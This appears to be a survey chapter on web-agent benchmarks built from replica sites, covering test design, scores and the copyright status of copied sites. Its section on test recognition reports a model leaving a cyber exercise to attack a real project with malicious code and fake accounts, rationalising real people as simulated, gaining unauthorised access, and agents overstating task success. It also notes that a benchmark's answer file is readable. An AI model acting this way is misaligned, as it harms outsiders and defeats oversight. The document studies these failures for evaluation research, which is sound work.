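The CUA-Gym and Echoverse experiments seem to differ on whether more sites or more practice helps most, but both results could be true. With 3,000 training runs in CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues found that using 80 applications instead of 10 helped only modestly. Doubling the runs to 6,000 on the same 80 applications helped considerably more. In Echoverse, extra runs stopped helping on live sites beyond 6,400, while extra replicas continued to help. The CUA-Gym experiment ended at about the point where Echoverse's live scores levelled off, which could explain the difference. It also measured success on desktop programs, so it doesn't show how many sites an agent must practise on to do well on the live web.

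## MyPCBench and SentinelBench: replicas filled with a user's records or built for long waits

On the replicas described so far, a user's records usually cover only one site, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. Two benchmarks from 2026 each remove one of these limits. MyPCBench gives a fictional user accounts on 17 replicas, with records that are consistent across them. SentinelBench changes its replicas on a schedule during each trial to test whether an agent can wait for an event and then respond to it.

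### One dinner, recorded in five places

*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated Linux computer that belongs to Michael Scott, a branch manager at a paper company in the American comedy series *The Office*. Its browser is already logged in to 17 replicas of consumer products, including Gmail, Chase, Delta, Airbnb and OpenTable. The replicas, which the team built with Claude Code, together have 226 database tables with about 42,000 rows, including 1,812 bank transactions, 2,398 emails and 679 calendar events.

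All these records come from one file, which describes Michael's job, finances, friends, habits and travels. Each event in his life has a single entry, and every program that fills an app with records reads the same entry. One entry is for a romantic dinner with Holly at Cooper's Seafood House on 28 March 2026. It produces records in five apps, and an agent could go wrong if any of them were missing:

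| App | Record of the dinner | What an agent might wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bookings | A table at 7:30 pm | Michael has no table, so it should book one |
| Calendar | An event that evening | He is free for a work call |
| Bank | The restaurant's charge | He never went, or he spends less on meals than he does |
| Email | A message about the dinner | The booking didn't go through |
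| Chat | A plea to his colleague Jim for advice on what to wear | The dinner is with a client |

The entry also adds searches to the browser's history, such as one for the right wine with steak. A trip to Philadelphia creates even more records: a lodging booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry, two boarding passes, three emails and several chat messages.

The apps also have to stay consistent with each other while the agent works. When the agent orders food, the delivery site posts a charge to the bank and sends a confirmation email. Without this link, an agent that checked the bank account to confirm its order would find no charge and might order the meal again.

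Jang and colleagues also plant some contradictions to test whether agents read all the relevant sources. This makes accidental contradictions more harmful, because the grading criteria allow only for the ones the team knows about. An agent could lose points for correctly reporting an accidental mismatch between the calendar and the bank.

### Resetting the whole computer

MyPCBench runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose disk is a file on the tester's computer. The harness saves a snapshot after the machine first starts. During a trial, all changes go into a separate layer on top of the snapshot, and the harness resets the machine by discarding that layer. This restores the 17 databases together, along with the browser's cookies and history and the mail folder, and removes any documents the agent saved. If a tester instead reset each database separately and missed one, the bank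 might show a charge for a dinner that the restaurant site no longer listed.

The machine takes about 90 seconds to start. If each of the benchmark's 184 tasks requires a fresh start, a tester with one machine will spend about 4.6 hours waiting. Each machine also needs 8 gigabytes of memory, so running a thousand trials at once would take 8,000 gigabytes. Each of REAL's agents needs only a browser.

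REAL locks its dates, but restoring a snapshot does not necessarily keep the date fixed. By default, MyPCBench dates its records relative to the day the machine is built, and its restaurant site offers tables on only 31 dates. If the machine takes the current date from the computer it runs on, as virtual machines normally do, an agent asked to book a table for next Friday will eventually find none. Testers can rebuild the machine with newer dates, but its records will then differ from those used to produce earlier scores.

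### Tasks from people who use assistants

The team read 2,749 paraphrased requests from the online community around OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. They dropped duplicates and requests that a simulated computer can't fulfil, such as phoning someone's mother, and rewrote the rest to fit Michael's records. The tasks include working out how much he usually tips for food deliveries and deciding whether his credit card can cover trips to both Jamaica and Barbados. The agent receives his name, his email address and a list of the apps, and has to find everything else itself. About 68% of the tasks involve more than one app.

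A model judge grades each run against 3 to 13 criteria, 1,191 in total. For each criterion, it receives the agent's actions and all the screenshots. Jang and colleagues report that people had already checked this method in their earlier benchmark, Odysseys. The apps keep their records in databases, so the team could instead have compared the records before and after each run, as Echoverse does. A judge working from screenshots can miss a second booking if the agent never opened the page that lists it.

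The table gives the share of tasks in which each model met every criterion. The figures come from the paper and from Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official leaderboard as of July.

| Model | Paper | Leaderboard | Average steps, paper | Average steps, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 58.2% | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 50.5% | 45.8 | 45.8 |
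| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 45.1% | 45.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 23.9% | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6% | 7.6% | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 6.5% | 69.2 | 69.2 |

The two Claude models and the two Qwen models have exactly the same average number of steps in the paper and on the leaderboard. Most likely, someone graded the same runs again with a different judge or revised criteria. If so, Claude Sonnet's score rose by more than 11 points without any change in what it did. The leaderboard may instead list the old step counts beside scores from new runs. In either case, the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

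*Qwen-CUA* later reported 62.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 58.7% for its own model and 47.3% for GPT-5.5, all working only through the screen. Jang and colleagues had measured GPT-5.5 at 23.9% under the same condition. Changes in grading could explain much of this difference too, and the newer runs may have been allowed more steps, since the leaderboard lists a limit of 200 for the first two models instead of the original 100.

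### Where agents failed on Michael's computer

Tasks that involved more apps were harder. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 66% of single-app tasks but only 36% of the 22 tasks that involved seven or more apps. GPT-5.5 fully completed one of those 22. Some drop is expected because longer tasks have more to get right, but the average share of criteria that Opus met also fell, from 87.4% to 67.9%.

Jang and colleagues sorted the judge's explanations for failed criteria into five types. In 354 cases, the agent declared the task finished too early, and in 323 it never opened an app that the task required. One agent visited nine apps but not the restaurant site, where it was supposed to make a reservation. Agents gave up after an error in 129 cases and left a document unsaved or unfinished in 47. In the remaining 31, the agent made up facts about Michael. The team warns against reading these counts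 as precise rates, because they depend on one judge.

Another kind of failure arises from a difference between the replicas and real services. The agents could type commands as well as click, and the apps ran on the same computer, so the Claude models sometimes requested records directly from an app's server. An assistant using a live bank's website would rarely have such easy access to the records behind the pages. In one task, Claude used 55 rounds of these commands to investigate three projects but never opened them, and the judge failed it.

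The ability to type commands did not reliably raise scores. It raised GPT-5.5's score from 23.9% to 29.3%, but only with a hint about when to use commands. In *Qwen-CUA*'s experiments, it shortened the runs of two Qwen models but lowered their scores, from 58.7% to 55.1% and from 51.6% to 41.8%.

### How realistic is Michael Scott?

Jang and colleagues argue that the series gave their coding agents enough material to create a large, coherent set of records. They also say that the replicas' pages and supported workflows match those of the originals, but report no measurements of this. The shopping site has only 90 products, so finding the right one is much easier than on Amazon.

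Michael is also a well-known character, so a model may have learned who Jim and Holly are during training, whereas it would not have learned about a real user's friends. This could help it interpret a message, or lead it to answer from its training instead of looking something up.

Real records are probably also messier. A friend may pay in cash, a card charge may appear three days later under an unfamiliar company name, or a cancelled dinner may stay in the calendar. MyPCBench includes only the contradictions its makers thought of, so an agent that relies on consistent records may do worse on a real person's computer.

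The team acknowledges that one user can't show how well agents serve people of other ages or in other countries, and that a fictional manager's records are not truly sensitive. Phrasing also affects performance. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 74 tasks from REAL and Odysseys in the words of different simulated users, and average task completion fell by 36%.

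### Replicas that change on a schedule

On MyPCBench, if an agent waits for an email, it will normally never arrive. Real tasks often involve waiting, such as for a price drop or a colleague's reply. According to Microsoft's *Tell me when*, a 2025 blog post that previewed SentinelBench, agents can check email and prices but fail at such tasks because they don't know when to check.

Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, test this with 100 tasks on ten replicas, modelled on products such as Gmail, LinkedIn, Spotify and Robinhood. In one task, the agent has to watch a jobs page, apply when a new job mentions Kubernetes (a program for running software on many servers), and tell the user. A trial works like this:

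1. The harness loads the starting records, a list of events with their times, and the database query that will grade the task.
2. The agent receives the request and a temporary web address. When its browser opens that address, the server forwards it to the real starting page and starts the clock, so the time the browser takes to launch doesn't count.
3. At each scheduled time, the server writes an event to the database, and the new job, email or song appears on the site. Share prices move gradually between preset values.
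4. The agent fills in a contact form when it believes the task is done. Opening the form stops the clock and cancels the remaining events.
5. The server runs the grading query and then restores the databases for the next trial.

The event that the agent is waiting for comes between 10 seconds and 10 minutes into the schedule. The team drew this time at random once for each task, before a coding agent wrote the task and scheduled the other events around it, so the time is the same in every trial. A setting called the speed factor, *k*, stretches or compresses the whole schedule. An event planned for time *t* happens at *t*/*k*, so a job planned for 240 seconds appears after 960 seconds when *k* is 0.25.

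This schedule replaces the other people who would change a live site. It makes the site's behaviour repeatable, but two trials can still differ because agents look at the page at different moments. A slow connection to the model also delays the agent while the clock keeps running. The events don't depend on what the agent does, so a colleague's email arrives in the sixth minute whether or not the agent has asked for it.

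### What waiting costs

SentinelBench measures reaction time, the time between the event and the agent's report. If the job appears after 960 seconds and the agent applies and reports at 1,010 seconds, its reaction time is 50 seconds. Agents can also report how much text they processed, which can be converted into a cost in dollars. An agent that checks constantly will react quickly but cost more.

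In 38 tasks, the agent only has to notice something and report it. In another 42, it also has to do something on the site, such as open messages or buy shares, and the grading query checks for the result. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it hasn't reported success by the end. These 20 tasks penalise an agent that always claims success just before time runs out, but they also let an agent that never reports anything score 20%.

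Maldaner and colleagues gave each of three models two ways to wait. A **sleep** tool pauses the agent for as long as the agent chooses. A **watch** tool, which they call `wait_for`, compares the page's text with an earlier copy every second and calls the model only when it finds new changes to ask about. The third column below leaves out the 20 tasks in which nothing happens.

| Model and tool | All 100 tasks | 80 tasks with an event | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
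|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, watch | 75% | 70% | $0.23 | 52 seconds |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 68% | 68% | $1.17 | 42 seconds |
| GPT-4o, watch | 48% | 36% | $0.13 | 23 seconds |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 46% | 33% | $0.29 | 49 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, watch | 48% | 36% | $0.01 | 60 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 49% | 38% | $0.02 | 124 seconds |

The choice of tool affected cost far more than it affected success. With the sleep tool, agents paused for only 5 or 10 seconds at a time, or not at all, and each pause led to another look at the page, which added to the cost. The seven-point difference between GPT-5.4's two overall scores could be due to chance. The reaction times cover only successful trials, and Qwen's are long partly because the team ran that model on its own hardware, which was slower.

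The differences widened when the team stretched the schedules to 40 minutes. GPT-5.4 completed 69 tasks with the watch tool, at a median cost of $0.48, and 56 with the sleep tool, at a median of $4.65. With the sleep tool, it reacted about 16 seconds sooner when it succeeded, but one task cost more than $31.

Most failures with the sleep tool in these longer trials came from stopping too early. In the 10-minute trials, GPT-5.4 sometimes detected that the event hadn't happened but reported back anyway, as if the user had asked for a single check. With the watch tool, it was slightly more likely to miss an event and run out of time.

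### Artificial timing

Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of their events is artificial. Email tends to arrive during working hours, and concert tickets usually go on sale at an announced time, so a good assistant could learn when to check more often. That strategy would not help with events at random times. Most of the benchmark's events also leave a lasting trace, such as an email in the inbox, so an agent that checks late can still succeed. Few tasks involve temporary changes, like a brief dip in a share price.

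The replicas are "lightweight facsimiles", and the team warns that an agent may reach their limits if it explores for long. The team checked the tasks by hand and with coding agents. In one task about a payment failure, unrelated messages about a broken checkout page could reasonably have counted as the event, so they replaced those messages.

A live site could not provide such a test, because nobody can make the same email arrive at the same moment for every agent. Even a replica that followed real share prices would differ between trials. SentinelBench's drawback is that its trials take as long as the waits they simulate. GAIA2, an earlier benchmark built around software interfaces instead of web pages, skips ahead to the next event whenever the agent sleeps. Skipping ahead is harder with a browser, which uses the clock to check security certificates, run animations and update labels such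 as "posted 5 minutes ago".

### Long histories and changing sites are still separate

MyPCBench and SentinelBench control different sources of unpredictability in live services. On MyPCBench, an action can affect several apps, but other people normally do nothing. Testers can switch on replies from Michael's contacts, written by a language model. These make the chats more lifelike, but two trials may then differ. SentinelBench's sites change by themselves, but each task uses only one site.

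Many real requests involve both a user's records and a long wait. If an airline cancels a flight while the agent is watching for news, the agent may have to find another flight, move the hotel booking and warn the people Michael was going to meet. MyPCBench's event entries seem well suited to such tasks, since one entry produces matching records in several apps. A server could add those records during the trial, as SentinelBench does, instead of beforehand. Each trial would then occupy a whole virtual machine throughout the wait.

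## What replicas leave out: interruptions, redesigns and signs of a test

Even a replica with a user's full records and a schedule of incoming email is more predictable than most live sites. A real shop may cover its page with a cookie notice and a discount offer, fail to register a click while a script is loading, and move its search box in a redesign a year later. REAL has settings for delays and errors, but most replicas respond promptly, never interrupt the agent and never change their design. These differences can inflate an agent's score and reveal to the agent that the site is a copy. The second problem matters most when researchers want to know how the agent would treat real people.

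### Pop-ups on generated sites

*WebForge* describes a benchmark in which four AI agents, working in sequence, invent a task and build a website for it. In one task, the user wants to book a wedding venue for 80 guests in May 2026, on a day when the white roses are in peak bloom and the rent is in one of the two cheapest bands. The agents produce it in four steps:

1. **Plan.** One model drafts the task, and a second makes it harder and more realistic. Here the second model adds a 10% service fee and a preference for a Saturday, which leaves one ideal date.
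2. **Generate.** The next agent studies real wedding sites and then builds eight pages, including a price calendar and a bloom chart that the web agent has to read as pictures. The site has no server and keeps its state in the browser.
3. **Refine.** Another agent repairs faults and adds interruptions. On the wedding site, a cookie banner appears one second after the page loads, and an offer of a private tour covers the page after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds. Other interruptions include simulated network delays.
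4. **Validate.** The last agent follows the known solution in a real browser. The task survives only if this produces the right answer within 50 actions.

Of 1,260 tasks, 934 passed the last step. The pass rate was 89% for finding information but 64% for shopping and services, so the finished benchmark has fewer of the tasks that are hardest to test on live sites. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at publication, 75.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 69.9%. Every task had a working solution, but 107 were not solved by any model.

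In the validating agent's run on the wedding site, the tour offer popped up just as the agent was searching for the venue, so the agent had to close the window and type the search again. An agent that notices the pop-up loses little, but one that keeps clicking on the page underneath could waste all its steps.

None of the reported experiments measures how much the interruptions lower an agent's score. The closest one removes the whole refining step, along with the second planning model, and measures the share of tasks that remain solvable, which was 51.4% without the refining step and 59.5% with it. This difference reflects the repairs the step makes, not how agents cope with pop-ups. A simpler experiment could isolate the effect of the interruptions by running the same agents on the same 934 tasks with only the interruptions switched off.

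The random delay also makes trials less repeatable. A pop-up may interrupt one agent in the middle of a search after six seconds, and another on a different page after 14 seconds. A slow model is also more likely to still be on the first page when the pop-up appears. Testers could make the delays repeatable by reusing the same random numbers, and avoid the effect of model speed by tying the pop-up to an action instead of the clock.

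The refining step also makes some sites easier. The first version of the wedding site displayed form errors in the browser's own alert window, which many automation tools can't close. The refining agent replaced the alerts with red text beside the form. This made the task solvable, but a live site with such alerts would still stop a web agent that can't close them.

WebForge acknowledges several other gaps between its sites and real ones. Its shops have tens or hundreds of products instead of millions, and its sites run without a server, so they can't reproduce live flight availability or two people editing one document. As evidence that its scores carry over to real sites, it cites a separate benchmark of 100 hard browsing tasks, which it says ranked Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in the same order. Three models would land in the same order by chance one time in six, and WebForge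 tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller OpenAI models but not GPT-5.

### Six disturbances, one at a time

*StressWeb* makes the comparison that WebForge lacks. It generated ten clean websites with 149 tasks and ran eight models on every task, both under normal conditions and under six disturbances. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field correctly, so it isn't comparable with the success rates of other benchmarks. The table gives averages calculated from the eight models' results.

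| Condition | What changes | Checkpoints passed | Drop in points | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% | | 62 |
| Cluttered code | The page code contains split text, decoys and encoded content | 49.9% | 4.0 | 64 |
| Failed actions | Each click or text entry has a 35% chance of doing nothing | 46.2% | 7.7 | 67 |
| Distorted layout | Text changes size, and elements tilt or move | 45.8% | 8.1 | 64 |
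| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task and need different responses | 43.0% | 10.9 | 73 |
| Double-click, with a notice | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page says so | 31.3% | 22.6 | 87 |
| Double-click, without a notice | The same, but one click only selects the button | 26.2% | 27.7 | 91 |

Every model did worse under each of the six disturbances. Pop-ups, probably the most familiar of these to web users, brought scores about a fifth below what the models achieved without disturbances. The double-click rule lowered scores the most, but it is the least like a live site, where one click opens almost any link. It is better evidence about whether agents can drop a habit when the page stops responding to it, which they mostly couldn't, even with written instructions on the page.

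A live site would probably affect the scores differently. Few working sites ignore a third of all clicks, and a live site can combine a pop-up with a slow connection and an awkward layout, whereas StressWeb applied its disturbances separately. The effects also varied widely between models. Pop-ups lowered GPT-5.2's score by 15.7 points but Claude Haiku 4.5's by only 4.5. GPT-5.2 fell from fourth place on the clean sites to sixth, although the top three stayed in the same order. A tester who used only clean replicas could therefore choose the wrong agent when two are closely matched.

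The baseline results are a little odd. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint under every condition, averaging 7 steps on the clean sites and about 10 when actions failed at random. The models averaged 62 steps even on the clean sites, and the older o4-mini beat both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The harness may have suited some models poorly, as happened with GPT-5.5 in WebHarbor's tests. Where the average run took 91 steps, close to the limit of 100, many runs probably ended because the agent ran out of steps, and some of those agents might have worked out the double-click rule with more.

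Agents also overstated their success on the clean sites, and the disturbances made this worse. Under the double-click rules, agents claimed to have completed up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had. This matters for live testing because Microsoft's study of extended WebHarbor replicas found that the usual model judge tends to accept the agent's claims. Such a judge could miss many of the failures that a disruptive site causes.

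### The same site in six designs

A replica also leaves out redesigns, because it preserves a site as it looked when somebody copied it. In TimeWarp, Ishmam and Marino tested how redesigns affect agents by building an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. Versions 1 to 5 imitate web design from its early days to the present, using archived pages as models, and version 6 is a plain interface. The articles, products and tasks are the same in all six.

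The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of appearance, though. Some old versions have the search box at the bottom of the page or lack a table of contents, while version 5 offers suggestions as the user types and shows pop-up advertisements in the shop. An agent may need different steps to reach the same answer, as it would after a real redesign.

The table gives success rates for two small open-weight models from the Qwen family. The first reads either the accessibility tree or screenshots with numbered labels on clickable elements. The second always reads the accessibility tree.

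| Model | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, labelled screenshots | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on v1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on v5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
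| Qwen3 4B, trained on v1 to v5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Each version has about 100 test tasks, so one percentage point is roughly one task, and small differences mean little. But with labelled screenshots, the same model completed about eight times as many tasks on version 4 as on version 1. Its results with the accessibility tree varied much less. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents relying on vision are more vulnerable to redesigns, because the look of a page changes more than its structure.

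That may be too general. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, worked from plain screenshots and scored only 8.1% to 10.7%, but its score hardly changed across the designs. The numbered labels may therefore be part of the problem on old pages. People completed 97.1% of the tasks.

After training on version 1 alone, Qwen3 4B completed about one more task on that version but about nine fewer on version 5, half of what it could do before. The loss was generally larger on designs that differed more from the one it had trained on. Training on versions 1 to 5 raised its score on version 6, which it had never seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%. Variety may not explain all of this gain, because five versions also supply more example runs than one, and Ishmam and Marino found that more examples raised scores with their training method.

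The method for collecting the examples would also help after a redesign. A person refines a general plan for each task on one version of the site, and a stronger agent follows that plan on all six versions. This produced 757 successful runs from 768 attempts without separate human demonstrations for each design.

VeriEnv and WebHarbor give agents many sites to practise on, but each site has only one design. If a company wants an agent to keep working on one site, several plausible redesigns of a replica might help more than a closer match to the current page. Echoverse's experiment with date pickers in many designs also suggests this. However, the models in TimeWarp are small, and stronger ones may adapt to redesigns far better.

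### What could give a copy away

A person would immediately recognise many of these sites as replicas. REAL's shop is called Omnizon, and its addresses for starting and ending a trial include `/config` and `/submit`. Other replicas have a local address, the kind a browser shows for software running on the user's own machine. VeriEnv's copy of Discogs lists music with randomly generated titles, and MyPCBench's shop has only 90 products. On WebForge's wedding site, four of the five venues in the search results lead to a page headed "Content Unavailable". Missing adverts and a login that never expires are weaker clues.

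An agent that reads files or page code may find more signs of a test. WebForge's wedding site stores its answers in a data file, under the label `ground_truth`. The same file lists false confirmation codes, under `deceptive_codes`, which the site gives to agents that book the wrong date, menu or number of guests. The tester can tell from the code which mistake an agent made, and the code looks genuine, so it doesn't alert the agent. WebForge calls the stored values encrypted, but they are in Base64, a standard text encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. An agent that opened this file would learn that it was in a test and could also work out the right answer.

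The experiments on replicas described so far don't show how often agents notice such clues, or whether noticing them changes what the agents do. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, in which the models worked mainly through typed commands.

### Real people mistaken for part of a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in breaking into a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual safeguards against hacking off. Mythos 5 left the exercise and attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned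 actions in nine of 43 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 details showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue, with a program inventing the results of its commands.

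With about four added details indicating that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 details. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which seemed more aware that someone might be testing its conduct.

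The models also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many real programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. A web agent could reason about a shop in the same way. A thin catalogue and a lack of adverts are signs of a replica, but plenty of real shops are also small and carry no adverts.

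In a second experiment, eight models attempted 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote this in 24% of runs, and the others in under 10%.

An agent that believes a site is simulated may take risks it would avoid on a live site, whereas one that suspects its conduct is being tested may be more careful than usual. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models considered it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of this improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

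Models can also mistake a simulation for the real thing. During the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 once examined a security certificate and wrongly concluded that it had reached the real GitHub, although at another point it correctly decided that GitHub was fake. The opposite mistake, treating a live site as a simulation, is more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In these cases, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

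### Measuring skill and measuring conduct

In a test of skill, recognising a replica matters only if it changes how the agent works. The agent still has to find the right hotel and fill in the form, whatever it believes about the site. But if it thinks the booking is fictitious, it might take less care over cancellation terms, which would lower its score, or look for an answer file or a settings page, which would raise it.

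Researchers could measure how signs of a test affect an agent without using a live site. They could give the agent the same tasks on two versions of one replica, one with the original's name and web address and the other with an invented name and a local address. On an isolated machine, a tester can make the real address lead to the replica. Any difference in the scores beyond normal variation would come from the name and address. The agent's actions would show whether it had skipped checks or gone looking for the answers.

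Conduct is harder to measure because it may depend on whether the agent believes the site is real. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a room but not to pay for a non-refundable one without permission. If the agent pays anyway on a replica, it may be careless everywhere, or it may have concluded that no money was at stake. If it asks for permission, it may be reliable, or it may have guessed that the test was checking whether it would ask. A verifier that reads the booking records can't distinguish between these explanations.

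Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incident supports this, since Mythos 5 also used a simulation as its excuse while attacking a real person. Good conduct on a replica deserves less weight, particularly if the agent mentioned a test. The absence of any such mention is only mildly reassuring, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. Asking the agent what it would do on a real site is a poor substitute for observing it, because the models' answers differed so much from their actions.

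It is uncertain how far these results apply to shopping or booking. The exercises asked models to break into systems, so an attack was close to the assigned work, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that their findings extend to other situations. A web agent with an ordinary errand has less reason to harm anyone. But Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police during a browsing exercise, so an agent can involve real people in a test even without a hacking task.

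## Permission, copyright and the trade in replicas

An agent is less likely to notice that a site is a replica if it has the original's name, logo and photographs. But these belong to the site's owner or to other people, who may object to the copying, as United Airlines did in 2025. Some of the ways builders have handled this risk make replicas less faithful, and others make it harder for outsiders to check a published score.

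### What the law protects on a website

Different laws cover different parts of a website. The table summarizes the law in the United States, where most of the copied companies are based.

| Part of the site | What may protect it |
|---|---|
| Program code | Copyright |
| Visual design of the pages | Copyright, to an uncertain extent |
| Order of steps, such as choosing dates before a room | Usually nothing, though a patent is possible |
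| Photographs, descriptions and reviews | Copyright, which often belongs to sellers, photographers or customers |
| Names and logos | Trademark law, and sometimes copyright in a logo |
| Prices, departure times and addresses | No copyright in single facts, though Europe has a separate right in databases |
| Access to the live site | The site's terms of service |

A recording of a site copies its code along with everything else. Coding agents that rebuild a site write new code, so a copyright dispute over the replica is more likely to concern what appears on the screen.

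Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection. A booking site's sequence of steps is a method, but copyright protects the site's artwork and wording as creative expression. The arrangement of menus and buttons has elements of both, and the courts have not settled how to treat it. In Lotus v. Borland (1995), a federal appeals court allowed Borland to copy the menu commands of a rival spreadsheet program because they were a method of operation. The Supreme Court split four to four on the case in 1996, which left the ruling in place but set no national rule.

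The Supreme Court avoided the question again in Google v. Oracle (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code that defined commands many programmers already knew. The court assumed that copyright covered those lines, but decided that copying them was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors under section 107 of the act: the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the original work; how much the copier took; and the effect on the original's market.

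That decision helps replica builders, who also copy an interface so that skills learned in one place work in another. However, it concerned functional code, not photographs or page designs. In Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023), a portrait based on a photograph served much the same commercial purpose as the photograph, and the court counted this against the copier. A replica built to test software has a different purpose from a site that sells flights, so this point probably favours the builders too.

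Trademark law mainly stops businesses from confusing customers about who is behind a product. A copy of a bank's login page could fool customers if it were on the public internet, but they wouldn't see a copy kept on an isolated computer.

Terms of service are a contract, and they affect how researchers gather material more than how the replica looks. Many forbid automated visits. VeriEnv's coding agent worked from screenshots in an existing dataset and did not need to visit the sites, but the agents behind WebHarbor and WebAnything explore live sites in a browser. Building a replica this way could break a site's terms even if the replica uses invented names and data.

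Site owners have sued over automated collection of their data. United accused the travel seller Kiwi.com of scraping its flight data after their partnership ended, according to Aviation A2Z's *United Airlines Files Lawsuit Against Popular Travel Site* (2025). A Manhattan federal judge largely declined to dismiss Reddit's claim that SerpApi illegally scraped its content to sell for AI training, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide who is right. Both suits concern businesses accused of profiting from the material they collected, so they may offer little guidance on replicas built for research.

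### United's complaint about a copy of its site

In summer 2025, United's lawyers found a near-perfect replica of the airline's website, with the same menus, blue links, name and logo. They sent a formal takedown notice alleging that it infringed United's copyrights. AGI, Inc., the company behind REAL, had built the replica. The company's founder, Div Garg, renamed the site "Fly Unified" and removed the logo. This account comes from *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (The Star, 2025), a reprint of a New York Times report.

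The timing is slightly puzzling because Garg and colleagues had already listed the replica as FlyUnified in April 2025. The site may have kept United's branding after the paper gave it another name, or the complaint may have concerned a different copy.

The changes also don't fully answer the complaint, because United could still argue that the rest of the design infringes its copyright. Removing the name mostly addresses trademark problems, and removing the logo addresses one possible copyright claim. Garg told the newspaper he was not worried about further legal action. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, said that training AI on such sites could violate copyright, but that courts may eventually permit it.

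United once sued a Canadian professor whose complaint site, Untied.com, resembled its own, according to Skift's *United sues complaint site Untied.com for privacy invasions and copyright breach*. In United Airlines v. Cooperstock (2017), Canada's Federal Court ruled for the airline on both copyright and trademarks. The case shows that copying the look of an airline's site can be unlawful, but it is a weak guide to replicas in the United States, because Untied.com served real passengers, whom it could confuse, and Canadian law has no general fair use defence.

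### How four teams handled other people's material

REAL changes the sites' brands and uses invented data. Garg and colleagues also claim fair use in their conference paper, arguing that the work is "purely academic and non-commercial", transforms the originals, takes only the interface elements it needs and does not compete with the real sites.

The first of these grounds is doubtful. AGI has raised $10 million from investors, and The Star names it among the startups that AI companies pay to build replicas. One of the paper's authors is from Plato, which also sells replicas, and the paper's first version also lists one from Mercor, which supplies AI companies with experts who produce training material. Commercial use doesn't rule out fair use, since Google's copying was commercial too, but it makes the defence harder.

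The claim that replicas don't compete with the original sites is stronger, because FlyUnified doesn't sell real flights. United could reply that it might have sold AI companies access to an official test copy of its site. US courts sometimes count lost licence fees as harm to the market, but mainly where a market for such licences exists or is likely to develop.

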